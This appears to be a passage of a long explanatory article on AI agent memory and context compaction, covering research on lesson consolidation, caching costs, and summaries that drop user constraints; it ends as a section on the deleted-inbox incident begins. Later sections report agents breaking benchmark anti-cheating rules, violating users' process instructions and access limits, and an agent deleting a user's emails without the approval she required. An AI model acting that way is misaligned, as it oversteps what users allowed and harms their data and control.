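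On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites, a GPT-4 agent with workflows completed 35.5 per cent, against 23.5 per cent for the best earlier agent that worked without human-written guidance. Many WebArena tasks are near copies built from the same templates, so the researchers also ran a subset with only one task per template. The workflow agent completed 33.2 per cent of these, against 23.2 per cent for the best comparable agent. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the method has no way to learn from failures.

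Wang and colleagues kept a separate list for each website, so an average list drew on about 160 tasks. An agent that works for months would keep editing its list long after 160 tasks.

### Nineteen puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports what a team at the University of Illinois and Tsinghua University found when a model kept editing its memory. Their main testbed is a stream of puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark where the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle combines one of six ways of choosing objects, such as the largest one or those inside a frame, with one of seven ways of changing them, such as recolouring or shifting. The model answers with a short program, which a computer can check.

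The cleanest test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model wrote lessons from correct solutions to those puzzles, then tried to solve the same puzzles again using the lessons. When it consolidated all 19 solutions in one pass, it solved 18 puzzles. When it updated its memory after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved 10 (52.6 per cent).

The paper's main text gives the accuracy as 54 per cent, but its abstract reports that GPT-5.4 failed 54 per cent of the puzzles. The failure rate was 47.4 per cent.

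In one example from the appendix, the memory held a single entry after ten passes over 19 puzzles from all six families, or 190 updates. This entry was an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. Without the memory, the model wrote a few lines of code that solved all ten test grids. With the memory, it looked for a frame, erased nearly everything, and got all ten wrong.

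The gap between the two schedules shrank when the researchers repeated the 19-puzzle test ten times. One-pass consolidation averaged 70.0 per cent and updating after each puzzle averaged 55.8 per cent, with standard deviations of 7 to 8 points. Part of the original gap was probably luck, because the researchers had picked the puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved, and a model whose answers vary from run to run will do worse on a second attempt at puzzles chosen that way.

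The 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten attempts without memory give a better baseline. Its average accuracy on them was 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 after one pass of consolidation (an epoch), and 38.5 after ten. The original 19 puzzles are all among these 33, so if the model had solved them on every attempt, the average without memory would have been at least 79 per cent. Ten epochs of consolidation lowered accuracy by about 20 points, a large drop but less than half of what the 19-puzzle test suggests.

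The averages also don't show that after the first epoch, GPT-5.4 failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. If it had an even chance of solving a puzzle, it would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand times, so chance can't explain this. Since the overall average barely fell, the model must have solved the other 22 about 83 per cent of the time, well above its rate without memory. The lessons helped with the puzzles they fitted and kept the model from solving the rest. After ten epochs, it never solved 13 puzzles and solved the other 20 only about 64 per cent of the time.

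*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lists immunity to catastrophic forgetting among the advantages of learning through text instead of training. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a neural network trains on new tasks. An agent whose weights never change is immune to it, but the puzzle results show that the agent's memory can still keep it from using a skill. GPT-5.4 could solve the puzzles whenever the researchers removed the memory.

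### Which part of an update does the damage

An update can go wrong in at least three ways. The model may lose information when it first turns a solution into a lesson. It may repeat mistakes from earlier lessons that it reads while writing a new one. Or it may spoil a good lesson by rewording it. To separate these causes, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same 400 solved puzzles in the same order, forced it to update its memory after each one, and varied only what it could see or do. They then tested it on 50 unseen puzzles from the same families.

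| What GPT-5.4 could do with its memory | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Add, delete and reword lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, without rewording | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles and write no lessons | 76.6% |

With normal updates, 400 correct solutions raised accuracy only 4.6 points above the score with no memory. When the model could not change or delete anything it had written, accuracy rose from 43.2 to 50.0 per cent. This is weak evidence on its own, because the 43.2 is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, as large as the gain.

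The model scored 64.0 per cent when it could delete lessons but not reword them. The ban on rewording was the only difference from the normal update, and it closed 62 per cent of the gap to the solved puzzles. The model did worse when it could only add lessons, so removing them seems to help. Rewording can make a correct lesson vague, whereas deletion leaves the remaining lessons unchanged.

Accuracy was 70.0 per cent when the earlier lessons were hidden. The model wrote each lesson from the new solution alone, so a mistake in lesson 10 couldn't influence lesson 11. After 100 puzzles, accuracy was already 72 per cent with hidden lessons, compared with 48 per cent with visible ones. Both figures hardly changed afterwards, which suggests that the influence of early lessons does most of its harm near the start.

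The researchers attribute the remaining 6.6 points, from 70.0 to 76.6, to information lost when the model first wrote each lesson. Another possible reason is that the model gains more from reading code than from reading prose. The store that scored 76.6 held the solutions as program code, and a store of the same episodes in plain language scored 70.4, almost the same as the hidden lessons.

The three intermediate results have no error bars, and each test puzzle is worth two percentage points. The benefit of hiding lessons also vanished when the model consolidated eight puzzles at a time, scoring 56 per cent after 200 puzzles, against 58 with the earlier lessons in view. Because the model couldn't see its list, it couldn't avoid repeating itself. At that batch size the hidden list grew to nearly five times as many entries as the visible one and overflowed the context window before the end.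 The ban on rewording held up better. With batches of eight, the model scored 66 per cent when it could add and delete lessons, and 56 when it could only add them.

Updating less often also helped. When the model waited for 32 puzzles before each normal update, it reached 59.0 per cent instead of 43.2, probably because it could see which puzzles belonged together. Likewise, in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, agents scored 17 to 38 points lower when they updated in small batches than when they consolidated the same episodes in one pass.

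### How a lesson goes wrong

One fault occurs before the model writes anything, when it groups episodes that don't belong together. In one run, an entry for puzzles about objects inside a frame picked up a shape-matching step from another family and a colouring step from a third. No puzzle in the collection followed the combined rule. GPT-5.4 could tell the families apart. When the researchers let it choose what to keep, it eventually had examples of all six, but only after 71 steps and 568 puzzles. An agent that must write a lesson from every eight puzzles has to generalize long before that.

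Rewriting can also lose the conditions under which a lesson applies. In ALFWorld, some tasks ask the agent to examine an object under a desk lamp, and advice about the lamp is useful only for those tasks. After GPT-5-nano had rewritten one memory 200 times, 21 of its 38 entries began with advice to always light the target with the desk lamp, though only 8 of the 48 test episodes were lamp tasks. The lamp entries had displaced useful observations, such as that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. With this memory, the largest of three models tested completed 22 of the 48 tasks, compared with 41 at the start and 19 with no memory.

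A lesson can also lack a limit from the start. GPT-5.4-mini used 128 flawless purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop, to write eight workflows in the style of Wang and colleagues. The eighth was to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable" and no rule for when to stop. In 50 shopping sessions, agents with all eight workflows turned the page 421 times and bought something in 14 sessions. When the researchers deleted only the eighth workflow, the agents turned the page 181 times and bought something in 21 sessions. Perfect purchases rose from 7 to 14, and from 18 to 23 when GPT-5-mini was the shopper.

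Developers sometimes score each lesson so that useful ones rank highest, but rewording can defeat this too. In a run with ExpeL, an older method of this kind, the highest-ranked entry began as specific advice on tasks of the form "examine X with Y". After repeated edits, it recommended prioritizing actions that advance the current subgoal, which applies to any task. The program kept the vote count when the model replaced the text, so most of the entry's final 99 votes were for advice that had since been overwritten.

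The opposite fault is overfitting, when a lesson describes the examples too closely. The researchers repeatedly fed one model puzzles from a single family. It could still solve those exact puzzles, but its accuracy collapsed on simple variations. One lesson from an ALFWorld run covered only cooling a mug in the fridge and putting it in a cabinet that is already open, so it doesn't help with a tomato or a closed cabinet.

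### A memory of 18,282 tokens cut to 122

Most of these faults build up slowly, but a memory can also fail in one step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a failure in a test of Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which the model rewrites its whole memory at each step. The test used AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. At step 60 the memory was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model rewrote it in 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent of an agent with no memory. The paper calls this "context collapse".

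They describe one episode in one run. In their full results on AppWorld, Dynamic Cheatsheet still averaged 51.9 per cent, against 42.4 for the agent without memory. But the Illinois and Tsinghua team later recorded a similar episode with a different pipeline. One ALFWorld memory held 50 lessons totalling 48,506 characters. At the next update, GPT-5-nano merged them into a single lesson of 1,960 characters, meant to cover every type of chore. With the merged lesson, three models of different sizes completed 6, 10 and 13 fewer of the 48 tasks, and the largest model had the largest drop. All three still did better than with no memory.

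Zhang and colleagues designed their own system, ACE, so that no model rewrites the whole memory. The memory is a list of separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it proved helpful or harmful. One model attempts a task, another works out lessons from the attempt, and a third turns these into a few new entries. Ordinary code then adds them to the list without changing the existing ones. A program later compares embeddings to find and remove near-duplicates.

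The researchers tested this feature by running ACE without it, so that the model rewrote the list in full. On one set of AppWorld tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 63.7 per cent without memory, 67.3 per cent with full rewrites, and 76.2 per cent with ACE's normal updates. In the puzzle experiments, memory also worked better when the model left old entries alone.

ACE still depends on reliable feedback, because storing lessons as separate entries protects them from later edits but doesn't correct wrong ones. In AppWorld, an agent finds out whether its code ran. When the system labelled financial documents without correct answers to learn from, accuracy fell from 70.7 per cent without memory to 67.3 per cent with it.

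### Stronger models and longer runs

A better model might manage its memory well without such restrictions. To find out, the Illinois and Tsinghua team gave four models, each at its highest reasoning setting, full control of their own memory through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The models could inspect, revise and delete entries. The researchers tested them on 50 puzzles at intervals over 400 steps.

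| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models reached their best result between steps 32 and 128 and then declined. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were ten points below their no-memory levels, and GLM 5.2 had returned to its starting level. Claude Sonnet 5 was still eight points above its no-memory level, although the paper's caption describes every model as falling to or below that level.

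The size of the decline from the best result is less informative. The best of several noisy readings can't be lower than the last one, so some decline would appear even if the memory never got worse. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its score without memory. The paper's comparison of seven published memory systems has the same problem because it measures each system's drop from its own peak. Some drops are too large to be noise, such as the 50 points ACE lost on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini. But with Claude Sonnet 5 on WebShop, five of the seven systems lost less than four points.

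To test whether long prompts alone could explain the losses, the researchers padded the puzzle prompts with unrelated puzzles. Lengthening the prompts from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 by only 2.2 and 3.6 points. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of the first 99,000 tokens, but it makes length an unlikely cause of a 20-point loss.

The researchers also tried to compensate for one damaged memory with an automatic prompt optimizer, and accuracy rose from 47.9 to 66.3 per cent. The winning prompt instructed GPT-5.4 to study the examples first, treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint, and ignore the strategy if it conflicted with the examples. Much of the gain therefore came from prompting the model to rely less on its memory.

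### Where lessons did better than logs

Systems that rewrite experience into lessons sometimes beat a simple list of past episodes. The team compared three of them, ACE, Agent Workflow Memory and Dynamic Cheatsheet, with such a list on 100 AppWorld tasks. With Qwen3.5-27B, ACE completed 76 per cent of the tasks when it could learn from correct answers, against 73 per cent for the best version of the episode list and 66 per cent with no memory. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE completed 74 per cent without seeing correct answers, against 70 per cent for the best episode list and 68 per cent with no memory. With GPT-5-mini, ACE completed 10 per cent even with correct answers, against 14 per cent with no memory. On ALFWorld, the best episode list beat every lesson system with all three models.

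The wins are small enough to be chance, but the comparison also favours the lists. The team tried six versions of the list, varying the number of episodes or how they were chosen, and counted a lesson system as beaten if any version scored higher.

The lists on AppWorld and ALFWorld weren't verbatim logs either, because a model had summarized each episode once and left the summary unchanged. For AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B wrote a prose summary of each episode. For ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 condensed each one into a description, a cleaned-up sequence of steps and some guidelines. These results support keeping a separate account of each episode over merging and rewriting accounts, but they don't show that the account has to be verbatim. The best evidence for keeping it verbatim is the puzzle experiment, where a store of the original solutions did better than a plain-language version.

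The team expects that agents will eventually need abstraction for both compression and transfer. They concede that "raw histories grow unboundedly and resist compositional reuse", meaning that an agent can't easily combine parts of old episodes to handle a new situation. A list of every episode also retains information that is no longer true.

Lists of lessons can grow too. In the WebShop run, the list of workflows doubled from 8 to 16 while GPT-5.4-mini went through the same 128 purchases three times. Most of the new entries repeated old ones for a particular type of product, such as shoes or electronics. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), by contrast, describes workflow memories as compact because they grow with the variety of tasks rather than the number of episodes.

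### Two stores, and which one to read

The team's proposed remedy comes from the theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly set out in 1995. According to the theory, the brain stores individual experiences quickly in one system and extracts general patterns slowly in another, so a person can remember a new event at once without disturbing what they already know. A single list that a model rewrites after every task lacks this separation.

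In one experiment, an agent had a buffer for solved puzzles and a separate store for lessons. At each step it could keep a puzzle, delete something, or turn puzzles from the buffer into a lesson. It soon filled the buffer and wrote few lessons. The solver kept nearly all the benefit of memory when it could read only the puzzles, but did no better than with no memory when it could read only the lessons. Having both added a few points. An agent that could keep and delete puzzles but not write lessons did as well as one that could do all three.

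It is unclear how much an agent gains from choosing for itself whether to consolidate. According to the abstract, agents that choose are twice as accurate as those forced to consolidate. But in a table of results from ten runs, they lead by only 49.0 per cent to 43.2 when updating after every puzzle, and they trail the forced agents when updating after every 8 or 32. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures.

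*PlugMem* (Yang et al., 2026) starts from similar theories but reaches the opposite view of what an agent should read. Yang, Chen and colleagues argue that most of the information an agent needs for a decision is in abstract knowledge, while records of experience are long and mostly irrelevant. An agent recommending recipes needs the user's dietary restrictions, and rereading months of conversation would slow it down. An agent on an unfamiliar shopping site needs to know how people generally search, filter and check out, which would be hard to find among saved copies of whole web pages.

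In Yang and colleagues' system, a model breaks each episode into steps and labels each step with the agent's situation, subgoal and degree of success. It then extracts facts and procedures, which become the main units of memory. It labels the facts by topic and the procedures by the goals they serve, so that a search can find them. Another model condenses the search results for the current task, which cuts the amount of memory the agent reads by a factor of ten to a hundred or more. They report that the system outperforms general-purpose rivals and specialized memory designs on LongMemEval, a set of questions about Wikipedia, and WebArena.

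Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measures. Yang and colleagues measure how much useful information a memory provides per token, which favors compression. The Illinois and Tsinghua team put the whole memory into the prompt and measured accuracy, so the length of a store of episodes didn't count against it as long as it fitted. A developer with short histories and a generous budget is closer to the Illinois and Tsinghua setup, while one whose agent has thousands of episodes is closer to Yang's. The two question benchmarks also give PlugMem a fixed body of text to organize, so they show little about how well its knowledge would survive hundreds of edits.

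PlugMem still keeps the episodes. Every extracted fact has a provenance link that the search can follow back to the episode for more detail. Yang and colleagues call the episodes the "ground truth" for checking the extracted knowledge. If a model had reduced the peanut allergy to a vague note about diet, the search could still follow the link to the user's own words.

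## Long coding sessions: what summarizing saves and what it costs

Most of an agent's context window fills with the current session: the task, the files the agent has read, its commands and their output. A lesson or a search result takes up little space. The program resends the whole session with every call to the model, so if each call adds *a* tokens, call number *n* sends *a* × *n* tokens, and *N* calls together send *aN*(*N* + 1)/2. An agent that makes 200 calls and adds 2,000 tokens each time produces a log of 400,000 tokens but sends 40.2 million. Doubling the number of calls would almost quadruple the tokens sent.

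Compaction interrupts this growth by replacing most of the session with a summary. The money saved depends mostly on prompt caching, and the harm to the agent's work depends on which of the removed details it can find again.

### What 200 calls cost

Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5, a model sold for long coding work, at $4 per million input tokens. At that price the 200 calls cost $160.80, not counting the model's output. With prompt caching, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store new text and $0.20 per million to read it back. Each call in the example stores its 2,000 new tokens and reads everything before them. Storing 400,000 tokens costs $2.00 and reading 39.8 million costs $7.96, so the total falls to $9.96.

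Now suppose the program compacts the session into a 4,000-token summary after every 50 calls, when the context holds about 100,000 tokens. Three compactions cut the input from 40.2 million tokens to 11.1 million. Including the price of writing the summaries, the run costs $44.67 without caching, and compaction saves $116. With caching, the run costs $4.44, and compaction saves $5.52.

A compaction in the cached run costs about 12 cents: 8 for writing the summary, 2 for reading the old context and 2 for storing the summary. It then saves about 2 cents on every call, so it pays for itself within seven calls. This assumes that the program appends the summary request to the existing conversation, so that the model can read the old context from the cache. If the program instead sends the history under a different prompt, the provider charges full price for 100,000 tokens, and the compaction takes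 27 calls to pay for itself.

Compaction saves little in short sessions because it only reduces the cost of rereading old text, and storing new text costs more than rereading until about call 51, whatever the value of *a*. The price of rereading has also fallen. The same cached run would have cost $22.40 on Claude Opus 4.8 at June 2026 prices, more than twice as much as on Opus 5.5.

Opus 5.5 can read a million tokens at the standard price, so an agent could finish the example without compacting. Developers using the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 have more reason to compact, because Anthropic charges five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, even if most of it comes from the cache.

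### Why the log should only grow at the end

A language model processes a prompt in order, and its internal results for each token depend on the tokens before it. The provider can reuse those results only if everything before them is unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation, the system checks this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint, of the whole prompt up to a marked point and looking for the same hash among recent calls. An append-only log keeps matching because each new call begins with the text of the previous one. If the program changes one early message, the hash at every later point changes too.

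For example, a program might remove a useless 2,000-token file listing from near the beginning of a 100,000-token context. It then has to cache the other 98,000 tokens again, which costs $0.49 at Opus 5.5's prices, while reading them from the cache would have cost 2 cents. Each later call saves $0.0004, so the deletion takes almost 1,200 calls to pay for itself. Compaction also breaks the cache, but it leaves only a few thousand tokens to cache again, so one big cut is much cheaper than many small ones.

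*CADOC* (2026), a study of ways to shorten an agent's context, found that replacing old content as soon as the agent had finished with it removed 55.93 per cent of the input tokens but raised the cost of input by 3.67 per cent. As a remedy, it describes making several edits at once so that the cache is rebuilt only once for all of them, although the unwanted text then stays in every call until the batch is ready.

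By default, Anthropic's cache also expires five minutes after the stored text was last used, so a long test run can empty it. Storing the full 400,000-token log again costs $2.00, a fifth of the price of the whole cached run. A developer can pay $8 per million tokens instead of $5 to keep text for an hour.

### Deleting old tool output

Since most of a coding session is tool output, a program can also shorten the context without a summary, by removing old output. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool output, such as file contents and test results, made up 84 per cent of the tokens in a typical turn of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. They compared three ways of handling the history. The first kept the full history. The second, observation masking, kept all of the agent's reasoning and actions but replaced tool output more than ten turns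 old with a short placeholder giving the number of omitted lines. The third had a model merge 21 turns at a time into a running summary and left the latest ten turns intact.

The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. The table gives the share of bugs fixed and the average cost per bug.

| Model | Whole log | Old tool output masked | Running summary |
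|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Both methods roughly halved the cost for four of the five configurations. The exception was Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, whose median run lasted only 15 turns, too short to reach the first summary at turn 31. The cost per fixed bug also fell. Qwen3-Coder cost $2.42 per fixed bug with the whole log, $1.11 with masking and $1.19 with summaries. In An's conversation tests, by contrast, extraction hardly lowered the cost per correct answer.

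Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that both masking and summarizing save money without significantly lowering the success rate, which is true of four configurations. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, masking lowered the success rate by 4 points and summarizing by 9, and both losses were significant in their own statistical test. Overall, summarizing had no advantage over masking.

Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 52 turns on average with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the whole log. The researchers suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. When they asked the summarizer to add criticism of the agent's approach, the runs became even longer and the agent didn't fix more bugs. The evidence for this explanation is weak, since masking rather than summarizing lengthened the runs with Qwen3-32B. Writing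 the summaries accounted for up to 7.2 per cent of the cost, partly because each summary request contained new history that wasn't in the cache.

Combining masking with summaries gave the best results. On 50 bugs, the researchers masked old tool output from the start and summarized only after 43 turns, giving the summarizer the unmasked text. This cost 7 per cent less than masking alone and 11 per cent less than summaries alone. The reported gain of 2.6 points in the success rate amounts to little more than one bug. With the original interval of 21 turns, the combination was less economical because it broke the cache too often. In OpenHands, another coding agent, masking after ten turns worked badly and matched summaries only after the researchers lengthened the window.

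Whether masking saves money depends on the discount for cached text. If 84 per cent of each call's tokens in the 200-call example were tool output, masking would cut the input to 9.7 million tokens. But the window moves forward by one turn at every call, which changes text ten turns back, so the program must cache about 20,000 tokens again each time. At Opus 5.5's prices, the run would cost about $20, twice as much as leaving the log unchanged, even if everything before the window stayed cached. Lindenbauer and colleagues used 2025 prices, when cached text cost at least a tenth as much as new text, and their price list for Qwen3-32B had no cache discount. Their finding that the agents rarely needed old tool output doesn't depend on prices.

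A program can keep the benefit by masking rarely and in bulk. *CliffCompaction* (2026) lets the context grow to a threshold, then truncates tool calls and their output by fixed rules. It reports that this can match or exceed the performance of an agent with its full context, at lower cost.

### Seventy-six real sessions

People who work with a coding agent interrupt it, change their minds and take breaks, so their sessions may differ from a benchmark run. Santoni (2026), in *Contextual Memory Virtualisation*, studied 76 sessions one person held with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over three months. In one session, automatic compaction reduced 132,000 tokens of messages to 2,300.

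Santoni built a tool that saves a copy of a session's log and starts new sessions from it. A developer can spend forty minutes having the agent learn a codebase, then begin three tasks from the same saved state. The average session was 84,000 tokens, and loading it cost about $0.53 at the prices of the time. Santoni estimates from experience that rebuilding the same understanding takes 10 to 20 exchanges and 15 to 30 minutes. A verbatim log makes this reuse possible because the user doesn't have to decide in advance what the next task will need.

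The tool can also trim the copy. It replaces tool results longer than 500 characters with a stub and removes images and metadata, but keeps every user message and agent response word for word. Santoni calls this structurally lossless, but that holds only for messages after the most recent compaction. The trimmer discards all earlier lines, assuming the compaction summary covers them, so an instruction the summary left out is missing from the trimmed copy, though the saved original still has it.

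Trimming breaks the cache, and Santoni calculated how many turns a user must continue before it saves money. The calculation assumes that 90 per cent of the input comes from the cache. At Opus 4.6's prices, $0.50 per million tokens to read from the cache and $6.25 to store them there, a million tokens of context cost 0.9 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $6.25 = $1.075 per turn. A session of 100,000 tokens costs 10.8 cents per turn, and the same session trimmed to 60,000 tokens costs 6.5 cents. The first turn after the trim costs 37.5 cents because the program must store the whole context again. The savings cover that extra cost by turn 8.

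Few of the real sessions had that much to remove. The median reduction was 12 per cent and the mean 20 per cent. The 12 sessions in which tool results made up at least 15 per cent of the log file shrank by 39 per cent on average and broke even after 10 turns. The other 64 shrank by 17 per cent and needed 40 turns. Santoni concludes that users recover the penalty "within a small number of turns", which is true of the 12 sessions, but 40 turns is hardly a small number. The largest reductions, of 60 per cent and more, came mainly from skipping the history before an earlier compaction.

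The break-even point also depends on the assumed cache rate. An agent that works without pauses reads almost all its input from the cache, about 99 per cent in the 200-call example. At that rate and at Opus 5.5's prices, trimming from 100,000 to 60,000 tokens doesn't break even until turn 29. Santoni didn't measure whether trimming led to worse work, and one person's habits may not be typical.

### Five ways to compact

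Coding agents can now work for hours and compact their context many times in a single task. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested how this affects frontier models. They ran every test in OpenCode, the coding agent from the puzzle experiments, so that only the compaction method and the model varied. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had context windows of about a million tokens, and GPT-5.3-Codex had 400,000.

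The tasks came from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper, and the researchers used three papers. In ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild a program from scratch using its documentation and a working copy that it can run but not read. The researchers used two command-line file managers. In PostTrainBench, the agent has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model. The researchers ran each task twice per configuration.

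They compared five strategies:

- **Self-summarization**, the usual default, in which the model that does the work also writes the summary.
- **Pruning**, which adds to this by clearing old tool output, but only when that frees at least 20,000 tokens.
- **Offloading**, which also saves the full history to a file and mentions the file in the summary.
- **Discarding reasoning**, which removes the model's older thinking before it writes the summary.
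- **A smaller summarizer**, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of the working model.

The researchers first varied the threshold at which compaction starts, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Raising it from the lowest to the highest setting cut GPT-5.4's compactions from about 15 per run to two, and Opus 4.6's from about five to less than one, but their scores barely changed. Gemini rarely compacted at all, so its results show little about compaction. GPT-5.3-Codex did depend on the threshold, scoring 0.38 on PaperBench at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 upwards. Its scores fell in runs with eight or more compactions, while GPT-5.4's held steady even after sixteen. Newer models may write better summaries, or their developers may have trained them more on continuing from one. The study can't separate these explanations.

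For the large-window models, the tested range covers only 16 to 38 per cent of the window. Coding agents usually wait until the window is 90 to 95 per cent full before summarizing, so the study doesn't show how these models perform with nearly a million tokens in context.

No strategy beat plain self-summarization, and some did worse. On PaperBench, discarding old reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not hurt the other two models that compacted regularly. Opus 4.6 did about as well with Haiku's summaries as with its own, but Haiku's summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18. A method that works on one model may therefore fail on another.

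The offloading result is the most relevant to the choice between logs and summaries, because offloading keeps both. It made little difference to Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 on PaperBench, but GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.24 with it and 0.38 without it. The drop may be partly noise, since there were only two runs on each of three papers. A saved log helps only if the agent opens it, and this one was a single file at least as long as the context that had triggered compaction, so reading all of it would fill the agent's window again. The test shows that a file path in a summary isn't enough to make a log useful, but it didn't include a log with a search tool.

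The scores also include only runs that produced a valid result. Invalid submissions were common on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, but no strategy consistently produced more of them than the others.

### Rules that exist only in the context

Salle and colleagues then checked what the summaries had left out. The ProgramBench task gives three rules against cheating, which appear only in the first message. The agent must not copy the original program or use the internet, and it must write an original implementation. After a compaction in OpenCode, the agent sees only the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue, so it still sees a rule only if the summary restates it. The prompt for the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

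Claude Sonnet 5 read every summary and judged which rules it had kept. One of the researchers independently labelled 110 summaries and mostly agreed with the model. When they disagreed, the model had usually counted a rule as kept that the researcher considered lost.

| Model | Rules missing per summary, of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 | Compactions per run at the 160,000 threshold, all benchmarks |
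|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% | 27.7 |

Averaged over the models, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The researchers attribute the rise to each summary drawing on the previous one, so that a lost rule is never restored. MemGPT's recursive summary has the same weakness. The models that lost the most rules also compacted most often, so they make up more of the average at the later positions, which probably explains part of the rise.

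The researchers looked for the same pattern in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between people and coding agents. They took 44 sessions with at least one compaction and had Sonnet 5 list the constraints the user had given beforehand, 269 in all. Another pass checked whether each one appeared in the next summary. The summaries lost 19 per cent of the constraints overall. They lost only 6.2 per cent of feature requirements, such as a button to add, but 35.9 per cent of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8 per cent of the limits on what the agent could touch. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, found a higher overall loss of 24.5 per cent, but again a far lower rate among feature requirements.

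Salle and colleagues call the benchmarks compaction-friendly because an agent can recover most of what a summary omits by rereading its files, which show what it has built and what remains. But it can't recover a rule against using the internet this way, because the rule isn't in the code. The researchers also suggest that a model writes down only what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include the rules. A benchmark that scores only the finished product won't detect that they are missing.

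### Whether agents break the rules they lose

A missing rule does no harm if the agent never had a reason to break it. An appendix tests whether agents break rules more often after a summary drops them, and the results are inconclusive. The test uses the 60 runs on the two ProgramBench tasks in which the agent had broken no rule before the first compaction, and follows each rule from one compaction to the next. Agents broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 per cent) where the latest summary had dropped it, and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 per cent) where the summary had kept it. The difference could easily be chance. All 26 violations were of the ban on using the internet.

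According to the main text, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain it. The appendix supports this only for Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs. In 15 of their 21 violating runs, the two GPT models first broke a rule after a summary had dropped it. This doesn't prove that dropping the rules caused the violations, because those models' summaries dropped most rules anyway.

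In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant later (29 per cent) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19 per cent), a difference that could again be due to chance. The gap was widest for process instructions, where agents violated 4 of 7 dropped ones and 3 of 19 kept ones. These samples are too small to settle the question.

Preserving the rules would be cheap. Reading a thousand tokens of instructions from the cache on each of 200 calls costs four cents at Opus 5.5's price. Both methods in Lindenbauer and colleagues' study kept the original task in the prompt, so neither could lose the rules in it. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding model to decide when to compact, ideally at the end of a stage of work, and the program also puts the original task unchanged in front of the new summary.

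This would have protected all three ProgramBench rules, which arrive in the first message. It doesn't protect an instruction that a user types an hour into the session, and losing one such instruction can do serious harm. The next section describes an agent that deleted a user's inbox after an instruction went missing.

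## The deleted inbox: instructions that summaries leave out

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue posted on X that an AI agent had deleted emails from her inbox after she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue directs alignment work at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, and her post went viral. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people connect to their email, calendar and other accounts. Yue had typed the instruction at the start, and she said the agent lost it when the program compacted the session.

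Experiments later that year showed that compaction can cause this kind of failure, but they also cast doubt on whether an agent with the full log in its context would have obeyed.

### What Yue reported

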